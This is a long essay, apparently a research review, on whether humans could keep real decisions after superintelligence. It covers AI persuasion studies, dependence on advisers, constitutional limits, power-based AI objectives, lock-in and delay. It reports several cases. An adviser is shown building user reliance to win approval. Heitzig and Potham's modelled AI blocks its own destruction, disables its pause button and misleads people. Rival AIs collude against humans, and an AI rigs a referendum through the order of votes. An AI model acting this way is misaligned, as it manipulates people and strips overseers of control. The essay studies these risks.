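The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. So a single conversation gives an AI little lasting control over what someone thinks. An AI that people talked to every day might keep renewing its influence, but the experiments didn't test that.

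The experimenters told the AI which side to take, so their results concern its ability rather than its motives. For now, that ability mostly serves whoever gives the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a dispute had equally good AI, the companies supplying it could favour one side by deciding which positions their models would argue for. A superintelligence with its own aims could choose those positions itself.

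### Habitual deference

People also give decisions to AI systems that aren't trying to win an argument. *Who's in Charge?* looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
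2. her value judgements are not authentically her own;
3. her actions don't fit her values.

Someone might ask an AI for help deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The AI might disempower her by convincing her that the forest is scrubland, pressuring her to put economic needs ahead of wildlife, or writing a public comment for her that misstates her view. Asking for advice or taking it doesn't in itself count as disempowering.

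A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each count. In a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

| What the AI might distort | Mild | Severe |
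|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for its opinion | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

The potential for severe distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe cases involving values or actions were rarer, though each kind appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate cases were much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential for moderate or severe distortion of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software.

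Some conversations showed that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message the AI had written, and then regretted it, with some saying "It wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not tell the AI.

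The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so more frequent discussion of those topics doesn't fully explain the increase. But the people who rate conversations may have changed. If newer models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users will complain about those mistakes, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

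Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They were less approving when they had clearly acted against their own values, but more approving than average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Approval is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's judgement is still their own, and companies use it to train their models. In a separate test, the researchers picked the best of up to 32 answers using a standard scoring model of the kind that guides training. This did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

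The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation in isolation, and its classifiers sometimes made mistakes. It also can't show that AI made people dependent, because someone who asks an AI whether to shower or eat first may have struggled to make decisions before she used one. Most of the troubling cases were about personal decisions, and a man who lets an AI write his break-up message might still make up his own mind about whether humanity should leave Earth.

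### How an adviser could gain influence

Someone might come to rely more on an adviser over months even if no single conversation looked worrying. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) gives the example of a driver who starts asking an AI for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't find the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling it.

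Oberman models this with a number, ε, for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a higher η. The table starts with someone who doesn't rely on the adviser at all and assumes that δ is 0.02. The numbers are only for illustration.

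| Rounds | Reliance if η is 0.02 | Reliance if η is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 39% |
| 10 | 17% | 60% |
| 20 | 28% | 77% |
| Eventual level | 50% | 83% |

In this model, a person's power is what she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser tells her to do. Suppose her own choice is worth 1 and the worst possible advice is worth 0. If she follows the advice 77% of the time, she can guarantee herself only 0.23 on average, even if all the advice so far has been good. Oberman connects this to Pettit's idea of domination, in which power over someone counts whether or not anyone uses it. A kind adviser might make her life better while the amount she can guarantee herself falls.

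Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases what a person can guarantee, provided the adviser can recommend anything she could have done anyway. He also proves that an adviser rewarded for approval in each round does best by building up reliance if it gives enough weight to later rounds. In one worked example, the best strategy builds up reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A safety test at launch could therefore miss the problem if the adviser later had longer relationships with its users. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence would limit the loss, and wiping its memory often enough would remove the incentive, but neither would undo what its advice had already changed.

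These are proofs about a model rather than observations of people. The model assumes that advice doesn't change what people want, and that they either follow it or do what they would have done without it. A real driver might see an unexpected turn on the screen, guess that there was traffic ahead, and choose a third route. The model leaves out this way of using advice to think, so it can't show advice improving anyone's judgement. The trend in *Who's in Charge?* doesn't confirm the model either, because the study didn't follow the same people over time.

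### Loss of skill through disuse

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. *Who's in Charge?* points out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off in the relevant sense. She can still choose her destination. The loss matters if she needed the skill to see her situation accurately, work out what she cares about, or act on it. If members of a parliament could no longer follow a budget, the loss would be more serious, because they couldn't tell whether the AI's budget did what they had asked for.

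Losing the ability to judge unaided would also make the other problems harder to reverse. Someone who realises that an AI has been manipulating her can stop listening, and someone who has grown lazy can start checking again, but only if she still knows how. In the example above, if her unaided choices had become half as good, her guarantee would fall from 0.23 to about 0.12. Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves this out, because its baseline stays fixed at what people could do at the start.

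Knowledge may offer some protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and it doesn't show that using AI makes people less knowledgeable. Neither the persuasion experiments nor the usage study tracked people's abilities, so the worry about lasting loss of skill is based more on analogies like the driver than on data.

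### How experts rated the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covered people delegating key decisions to AI, AI making decisions that reduce people's control, and people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" as a result.

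The experts didn't rank this risk among the five most severe, and it wasn't one of the five they most often put in their personal top three. They still gave it at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Five other risks stayed above 10% with those precautions. A catastrophe meant, for instance, over a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. A related risk, overreliance on AI, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th for severity.

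This is weak evidence that loss of agency matters less than other risks in the long run. The experts looked only five years ahead. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to civil rights, but had no separate category for losing the ability to run one's own life, so a gradual loss of judgement would be hard to rate. The absolute figures also call for caution, because Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

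### Whether advice could improve judgement

AI might instead make people better at deciding. An AI adviser could explain its reasons, point out a mistake in someone's thinking, or ask what they care about before offering an opinion. Even Nesov's test of legitimate decisions would allow for people improving their thinking with tools they were free to use.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention research in which people got better at board games after exposure to programs that could beat the best human players. They also cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories, though other researchers have found that it can persuade people to adopt them. In their own experiments, participants felt they had learned more from the AI at full speed than from the slowed version. They suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, but people felt they had learned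 just as much from false claims as from true ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so whether people became better informed would depend on which model they talked to.

*Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials from 2025 that found no clear long-term benefit to well-being from sustained conversations with AI. But people can make wiser decisions without feeling happier, so the trials don't settle whether AI improves judgement. A more useful experiment would give half of a large group an AI adviser for a year, take it away, and then test how well everyone handled new problems. If the advised group did better alone, their judgement would have improved, but if they did better only while they had the adviser, they would still depend on it for good answers.

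### From present systems to superintelligence

The persuasion experiments show that AI can already out-argue experts in text, but not how much further a superintelligence could go. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from about 12 to about 37, added about four points. If each tripling adds the same amount, the next would add another four. But the AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, and few people could read three times as many in a quarter of an hour while also writing replies. So a superintelligence would soon need something other than volume, such as better arguments, closer knowledge of each person, or years of conversation. When limited to human speed, the AI was no more persuasive than coached debaters, so the experiments give little idea of what much better arguments could do.

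The evidence about deference probably carries over better to superintelligence, because it depends less on how clever the AI is. People already hand over personal decisions to systems that make obvious mistakes. A superintelligence would make fewer, so people would have better reasons to trust it and less practice at noticing when it is wrong. Its errors or lies would also be harder to recognise.

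People could ask a second AI to check the first. This would help if the two had different aims and people could tell which was more reliable. But participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Rival superintelligences might both sound convincing, and people might trust whichever one they were used to.

A superintelligence could also choose not to steer people. For example, it might argue equally well for leaving Earth and for staying, without saying which it preferred. People's judgement could then be their own, but only because the AI had held back, and they would find it hard to check whether it had.

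## Whether limits on a superintelligence could leave real decisions to humans

People might not want to depend on an AI choosing to leave decisions to them, so they could try to limit what it may decide. Governments already limit powerful bodies. A central bank can set interest rates but can't declare war, and if it tried, ministers and judges would notice and ignore it. A limit on a superintelligence would leave real decisions to humans only if they could likewise notice a breach and do something about it.

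### Rules written for comparable minds

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A citizen can challenge a minister's decision because she can follow his reasons, at least with some effort. Rost asks what would happen to the usual tests of good government if a superintelligence had a limited public role. In his imagined case, a constitution restricts the AI to one field, such as checking whether countries keep their treaties. Human institutions keep all other powers, must regularly renew the AI's role, and can suspend or dissolve it. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

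He sets six conditions, and treats failing any one of them as enough to make an arrangement inadequate.

| Condition | What it requires | Problem with a superintelligence | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | Its reasoning may be beyond any human | New political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what it does, question it and penalise it | They can't judge its answers | Better technology |
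| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It could overcome their controls | Better technology, perhaps |
| Non-domination | People can contest and constrain its power | The gap in ability gives it power they can't control | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | It does nearly everything better, so its role keeps growing | Better institutions |
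| Institutional resilience | The rest of government can cope if it fails | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost doesn't find that a superintelligence would meet any of the conditions outright. He is most hopeful about the ones that depend on technology or institutional design, and least hopeful about legitimacy and non-domination.

Rost's conclusion about legitimacy depends on why people can't follow the AI's reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes, even though its developer kept the method secret. People could have understood COMPAS if they had seen how it worked. A superintelligence's reasoning might include steps that no human mind can follow, even if people could see all of it. Rost accepts that better tools for inspecting AI could solve the problem if it turned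 out to be more like secrecy.

The conditions also protect people less when they fail at the same time. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question and replace its officials. Those checks work because legislators, helped by economists, can judge for themselves whether inflation is under control. If nobody can judge a superintelligence's work, people can't assess its reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions.

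Nobody has shown how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction. Rost's historical example of corrigibility is Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC. He dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Other Romans could have made trouble for a dictator who stayed on, but a superintelligence might have nobody to fear, so it would have to want to accept correction or be designed so that it couldn't resist. Rost also allows that an AI might work out for itself that accepting correction helps it keep people's trust.

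Even an obedient AI could gain a much larger role. Legislatures might give it more work because it had done so well, or let it exceed its powers in a crisis and approve this afterwards. The limits of its field might also be unclear, since an AI responsible for preventing pandemics could reasonably argue that farming, travel and housing all affect disease. People might agree to each extension and still be left with very little to decide.

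A right to object wouldn't necessarily stop this. In 2012 twelve national parliaments used a European Union procedure to challenge a proposed law on strikes and other collective action. The European Commission could legally have rejected their objections. It withdrew the proposal, but it cited a lack of support among governments rather than the objections.

Rost anticipates the complaint that he has built his conclusion into his tests, since democratic theory will reject a ruler that nobody understands. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, but this is only a partial answer because humans run all of those institutions. His better reply is that each failure may reveal a gap in the theory rather than a fault in the AI. For example, someone might defend an AI's authority by its results alone.

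People may also find it easier to keep some decisions for themselves than to supervise an AI's work. They wouldn't need to understand a superintelligence's reasoning to see that it had launched a spaceship without permission. Rost similarly suggests restricting an AI to fields where people can judge the results.

### An AI that aims to keep people powerful

Designers could also try to give the AI a reason to respect people's decisions. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose making human power the AI's goal. The AI would estimate how many different things each person could bring about if she wanted to, without trying to learn what she actually wants.

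For every goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability *p* that she would achieve it, allowing for her mistakes and limited knowledge. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham prefer, her power in bits is

log₂(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …).

Someone who is sure to get whichever of two things she chooses has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit, of power. With four such options, she has 2 bits. The measure squares each probability, so unreliable options count for less. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two prizes, she has at best a 50% chance of getting any given one of the four prizes. Her power is then log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

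The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favours those who have least. In the basic version, it divides 1 by each person's effective number of options, adds up the results, and tries to keep the total low. Someone with one option adds 1, someone with two adds ½, and someone with a million adds almost nothing. Taking away a person's last choice, by leaving them one option instead of two, raises the total by ½. Giving unlimited options to another person who had two would lower it by at most ½, so the AI would have no reason to make that trade.

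It might do so for two other people, however. Raising both of them from two options to five would lower the total by 0.6. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove a more general result. If ξ measures how strongly the AI dislikes inequality, no gain to *k* people with two options each can justify taking one person's last choice, provided that

*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

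The basic version sets ξ at 1, so it guarantees this protection against only one other person's gain. Protecting her against the gains of eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. An AI with that setting would focus almost entirely on the least powerful people. The AI also counts power in future years, and it avoids greatly reducing people's power now to give them more later.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human. The human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know which square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. So the goal can produce useful help without anyone telling the AI what help to give. But the robot had only one person's power to consider and an obvious obstacle to remove, so the test is weak evidence of how a superintelligence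 with this goal would act among billions of people. The later paper adds proofs but no experiments, and calls for independent researchers to look for flaws.

An AI that counts only one person's power can reduce other people's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one simulated user's influence while a bystander pursued goals in the same grid. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids. The assistants weren't trained to hinder the bystander, but moving a box for the user could block the bystander's path. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, and the results varied greatly with the goal the researchers gave them. Yang and colleagues measured influence by how much a person's actions affected what happened next, which differs from Heitzig and Potham's measure.

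Heitzig and Potham also use simple models to predict how an AI with their goal would treat people's orders. If people gave the wrong order 10% of the time, for example, it might do best to ask for one confirmation before acting. It would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. If they relied on it heavily, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about one another's likely behaviour if this helped them cooperate.

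Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these side effects would be undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when they increased human power by its measure. But the side effects would take an important decision away from people, because an AI that disables the pause button to protect human power has decided for them what that power consists of.

The measure could also miss a loss of influence over civilisation, because it counts all goals equally. Suppose a woman can achieve 1,000 personal goals, such as learning the violin, and can also settle three questions about humanity's future. Losing those three would reduce her power from log₂ 1,003 to log₂ 1,000, or by about 0.004 bits. Nobody can settle such questions alone, so the measured loss would be even smaller. Heitzig and Potham mention that the AI could also measure what groups can achieve together, which might register the loss of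 a working parliament. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give humanity's future relative to personal goals.

### Whether AIs could hold one another to the limits

Several AIs might enforce limits that people couldn't enforce alone. Rost considers only one superintelligence, but he thinks several with different aims could reduce the problems of resilience and domination. Bales imagines AIs building institutions to restrain one another. These institutions could remove the AIs' power over humans or make it legitimate, but he still thinks domination is likely if the AIs don't care about people.

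Some optimists think AIs could protect people without caring about them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, includes the argument that powerful AIs would have conflicting interests and that defensive AIs would be at least as clever as any attacker. On this argument, each AI would stop the others from dominating humanity.

But this could divide power over humans without giving humans any of it. Imagine three equally strong AIs, any two of which can overrule the third. A law that reserves some decisions for humans lasts only as long as two of the AIs support it, so humans still need the AIs' permission to keep their influence. Rival AIs may also agree to take that influence away. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the eighteenth century, yet they agreed to divide Poland among themselves.

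Rivalry protects a weaker party better when each rival would rather leave it independent than let another control it. The European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and the guarantee held for 75 years, until Germany invaded. AIs might want humans to judge their disputes because no AI trusted another to do it. Humans would then have influence that no single AI could remove and that each had a selfish reason to preserve. That would be closer to secured influence, but it would last only until the AIs found a judge they preferred, such as an AI they had built together.

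Having several AIs also helps less if they tend to fail together. If each of the three AIs has a 10% chance of turning against the law, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least two do so is 2.8%. If all three have the same flaw, it could be as high as 10%. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that systems built on humans are less likely to fail together. It cites 2025 figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software.

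Some designs reserve a role for humans. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a separation of powers for economies of AI agents, in which AIs make the rules, software carries them out and humans judge whether everyone has followed them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) would have AI systems, people, states and companies check one another. People could keep AI out of their area, much as communities can use environmental reviews to reject government projects.

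These powers would let people block some things if someone enforced their decisions, but would do less to help people choose their own direction. In *AgentCity*, the human judges can't propose rules, so the AIs would decide what people got to judge.

### A vote whose order someone else sets

Choosing the questions can be enough to choose the answer. Suppose people vote on whether humanity should:

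- A: settle planets around other stars;
- B: settle only the solar system;
- C: stay on Earth.

Three equally large groups disagree about whether people should go far away, fill the night sky with cities, or stay. The first group ranks the options in that order. The second prefers the cities, then staying, then going far away. The third wants everyone to stay, but would rather people went far away than filled the night sky with cities.

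Majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every option loses to one of the others. Suppose people vote on two of the options, and then choose between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Option introduced last | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| A against C | C | B | B |

The option introduced last always wins. An AI that sets the order can therefore choose the result without persuading anyone or miscounting a vote. It can also announce that the result has two-thirds support, even though two thirds of voters prefer the option that lost in the first vote.

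Voters could try to think ahead. If C comes last, people who like A best can see that A would lose the final vote, so they might support B from the start, and B would then win. But if everyone votes this way, the AI can still determine the winner by choosing a different order. B wins if C comes last, C wins if A comes last, and A wins if B comes last.

The order of the votes matters because each option would lose to one of the others. If the people who most want to stay on Earth preferred B to A, B would beat both other options in any order. An AI that wanted people to stay would then have to leave B off the ballot, and C would beat A by two to one. The AI might justify this by saying that settling the solar system was impractical, which voters might be unable to check.

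People could have little influence over a referendum that an AI framed, even if the AI carried out the result. They would have more influence if they could add options, compare every option with every other, and vote again later. Drawing lots for the order of the votes would stop the AI from choosing it, but the result would then depend on chance. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the AI can't simply discover what the majority wants. People would have to bargain, or agree on their own way to break the deadlock.

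### What a real reserve of human decisions would need

The limits would first have to specify which matters are reserved for humans to decide. These would need to include existential questions, such as whether humans may leave Earth or alter their own nature, as well as personal freedoms. Humans would also need the means to carry out their decisions, since a vote to leave Earth would achieve little if AIs owned every rocket and refused to let humans use them.

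Some cases would be borderline, such as whether a gene therapy that prevents heart disease counts as altering human nature. If an AI settled such cases, it could shrink the set of decisions reserved for humans without openly breaking a rule, so humans would have to settle them. They would also need to control which questions came to a vote and which options appeared on the ballot.

Someone would then have to enforce the reserve. If AIs enforced it by choice, people would have influence only as long as the AIs allowed it. A design that made breaches impossible would be safer, but nobody knows how to build one for a superintelligence. People could enforce the reserve themselves only if they had something that the AIs needed and couldn't take from them, and Sparrow would require them to be able to overthrow the AIs. Without such power, their best chance might be rival AIs that each benefited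 from keeping humans involved, and rules that anyone could see being broken. People could spot an unauthorised spaceship with telescopes that the AIs didn't control, but it would be much harder to spot an AI quietly changing what people valued.

People would also need a way to revise the reserve, because they might find they had left something out. But if they could give decisions away by an ordinary vote, they might gradually hand them all to an AI that kept doing better. Rost's requirement of regular renewal would help if the AI's authority ended whenever people failed to renew it. Decisions would then return to humans by default, even if they couldn't agree on what to do next.

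Renewing the AI's authority could become a formality once people couldn't manage without it. They might have to take some decisions back from time to time, and accept worse results for a while, to make sure they could still make those decisions themselves. A rule that nobody could change would prevent people from giving away the decisions reserved for them, but it would also bind later generations to a list drawn up before they were born.

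## Whether choices made before superintelligence would count

A list of decisions reserved for humans could bind people who had no part in writing it, but writing one might be the best chance people get to influence what comes later. People can still choose whether to build a superintelligence, what goals to give it and whose orders it should follow. If those choices lasted, humans would have shaped their future even if no later human could change it.

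One objection is that the effects of these choices wouldn't last. Few people a thousand years ago could have predicted how their decisions would affect life today, and the effects of most choices seem to fade or get lost among other causes. The philosopher William MacAskill answers this "wash out" objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly for a while but always settles in one slot. He thinks societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, can't fix their successors' values, and make mistakes, and that advanced AI could remove all three limits.

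### How an AI could preserve a decision

MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, an economy could be locked into an endless cycle of booms and slumps.

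Suppose a government with no serious rivals wants to keep a constitution in force forever. In MacAskill's summary of the argument, it could:

1. train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give the AI the means to enforce it, for example by building police and military robots that obey the constitution;
3. store copies of the AI in several places;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that the AIs now doing the work haven't drifted from its goals.

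Digital copies make the third step much more reliable than a monastery or a court could. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in any year, and a machine compares all the copies once a year and repairs any that differ from the majority. The original is then lost only if most copies are corrupted in the same year.

| Copies | Chance of losing the original in a given year |
|---|---|
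| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | About 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 | About 1 in 100 million |
| 9 | About 1 in 8 trillion |

With nine copies, the original would probably outlast the Sun. But that estimate assumes that copies fail independently, and a virus could change all of them at once. Copying would also preserve any mistake in the original.

The first step, giving the AI the right goal, is the hardest. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that nobody has a method, even in theory, for making an AI deeply and reliably value what people care about. If the builders got the goal wrong, their decision to build would still count, because everything afterwards would follow from it, but they would not have chosen the future it led to.

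### Why early power might not wear off

AI could also help people keep power themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Less drastically, rulers might stop ageing. They could also design new people or AIs to approve of them, so they wouldn't need a secret police. Individuals might make their own beliefs permanent too. A religious zealot could have his mind altered so that no evidence would ever make him doubt.

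After superintelligence, fewer things would upset a ruler's plans. Once people and AIs had invented nearly everything possible, no new weapon or industry would overturn the existing order. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. Several powers might each hold their territory indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this might be true between stars, in which case whoever claimed a star first might keep it for good.

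A ruler wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in every period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which would take 10,230 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. So the argument works only if rulers get much better at keeping power, which past rulers rarely managed for long.

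MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He isn't confident that those events will happen, and the estimate doesn't come from a model. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, treats lock-in as a weak point in his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. The case for digital storage is fairly strong because it relies on familiar engineering, but the case that someone will manage to put the right goal into an AI and then meet no effective resistance for millions of years is much more speculative.

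### How the same method could exclude people or protect them

Lock-in could end human influence or protect it, depending on the constitution the AI enforces. One constitution might forbid humans from ever overruling the AI or building another. A second might require the AI to carry out whatever humanity decides, in votes that people organise themselves, about leaving Earth, altering human nature and creating new AIs. The AI could enforce either equally well, using the same stored copies and robots.

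Under the second constitution, people born a thousand years later could still make the largest decisions. Their influence would still depend on the AI granting it, but the AI would have no motive to stop. An early generation could thus give later generations more freedom than they could win for themselves.

The guarantee could fail even if no one broke it. If parents could choose their children's preferences, one generation could raise children who would never want to leave Earth. Those children would vote freely, and the AI would honour the result, but their parents would have decided it. MacAskill worries that people might entrench the morality of their own time in this way even without a dictator. A lasting guarantee of human choice would therefore have to limit how people shape one another's wishes. That would be much harder to write into a constitution than a right to vote, because parents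 already influence what their children want and few people would want an AI to stop them.

### Rules that later people never agreed to

Most people alive today might have no part in writing the constitution either. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest, even if no small group seizes power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in September 2026 that AI could go very badly either because humans lose control of the future or because one person or company gains too much power, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). If a few companies or states wrote the rules, everyone else and their descendants would live under them.

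Written constitutions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and suggested that every constitution should expire after 19 years. The United States didn't adopt his idea, but later Americans have had other ways to escape the founders' choices.

Americans could amend the Constitution, which takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and they have done so 27 times. Judges could also read the same words differently. The Supreme Court held in 1896 that equal protection allowed racial segregation, then held in 1954 that it forbade segregation in public schools. And people could ignore the rules, as the founders did. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to any change, but the Constitution took effect once nine had ratified it. An AI that faithfully enforced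 the Articles would have prevented this.

An AI-enforced constitution could include an amendment procedure, but it might prevent people from changing the system by reinterpreting the text or by breaking the rules and starting again. MacAskill compares checking with the original AI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. This would stop judges from twisting the text, but also from improving on the views of the people who wrote it. And nobody could break the rules and start again if the AI controlled every police robot.

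There are reasons to make some things hard to change. MacAskill asks whether anyone would want to risk a fascist regime someday taking over their society. If a majority could amend everything, it could abolish elections and leave later majorities no way to amend anything. Germany's constitution deals with this by forbidding amendments that weaken the protection of human dignity, though its last article allows the German people to replace the whole document. An AI could similarly protect only the procedure people use to change everything else. But that would still stop a later generation from permanently handing all its decisions to an AI, even if the choice were unanimous.

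### Keeping options open

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill, a moral philosopher, says he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. If so, people have good reason not to settle its rules permanently yet.

He and the philosopher Toby Ord have both proposed a long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best before committing to one. Meanwhile, people would carry on with their lives and could experiment with anything they could undo, but they would put off steps such as dividing up the stars, giving an AI an unchangeable goal, or redesigning human wishes. In a long reflection people would have to reach the conclusions themselves, whereas under Yudkowsky's plan, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI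 would work out what they would conclude.

By Nesov's figures, even a thousand years of waiting would put only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies out of reach. But getting everyone to wait would be hard. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If stars belonged to whoever arrived first, a group that left early could take nearly everything while the rest were still debating.

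A period meant to keep options open would therefore need something that could find and stop every unauthorised launch, and anything that powerful might also be able to close those options off. MacAskill notes that a world which agreed at first to only a few minimal moral rules might end up with far more extensive ones. An expiry date would help, and he thinks countries might want AI-enforced treaties that don't last forever. But whoever ran a fifty-year treaty could use that time to make sure it didn't expire.

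The quality of the reflection matters too. MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views against opponents, which a dictator never has to do. People who asked the same persuasive AI for advice throughout might end up agreeing because of that advice.

### The case for waiting to build it

The simplest way to keep options open is not to build a superintelligence yet. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Requiring public support would give ordinary people some say in whether to build it, though the statement leaves open how to measure that support, and people born later couldn't be asked.

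Aguirre's own argument starts from the race between companies and countries. He thinks it can end in four ways:

1. The competitors agree to stop, or somebody makes them.
2. One of them wins and stops the others.
3. They destroy one another's ability to continue.
4. They all keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He argues that a country about to lose everything would attack before its rival could win, so the second outcome probably turns into the third. In the fourth, nobody has time to learn to control what they are building. If he is right, stopping is the only outcome that leaves people in charge. He also thinks that a world full of powerful AIs beyond human control might be good to live in, but that it "wouldn't be our world".

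His argument works less well if countries can't tell who is winning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might fail to notice that a rival was about to win, or attack one that wasn't. Rendall and colleagues conclude that racing exposes a country to defeat, war, and losing control of AI, and that only the last of these risks is new.

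Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a ban because there is no technical solution in sight for keeping humans in control of AIs vastly smarter than they are. This argument includes no date for lifting the ban, and it would support a permanent ban if no solution were ever found.

### The case against delay

The most direct argument against waiting is that people die in the meantime. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) reports critically on the investor Marc Andreessen's suggestion that any slowing of the AI industry is akin to murder. His language is extreme, but the concern is reasonable, because about 60 million people die every year and a superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them.

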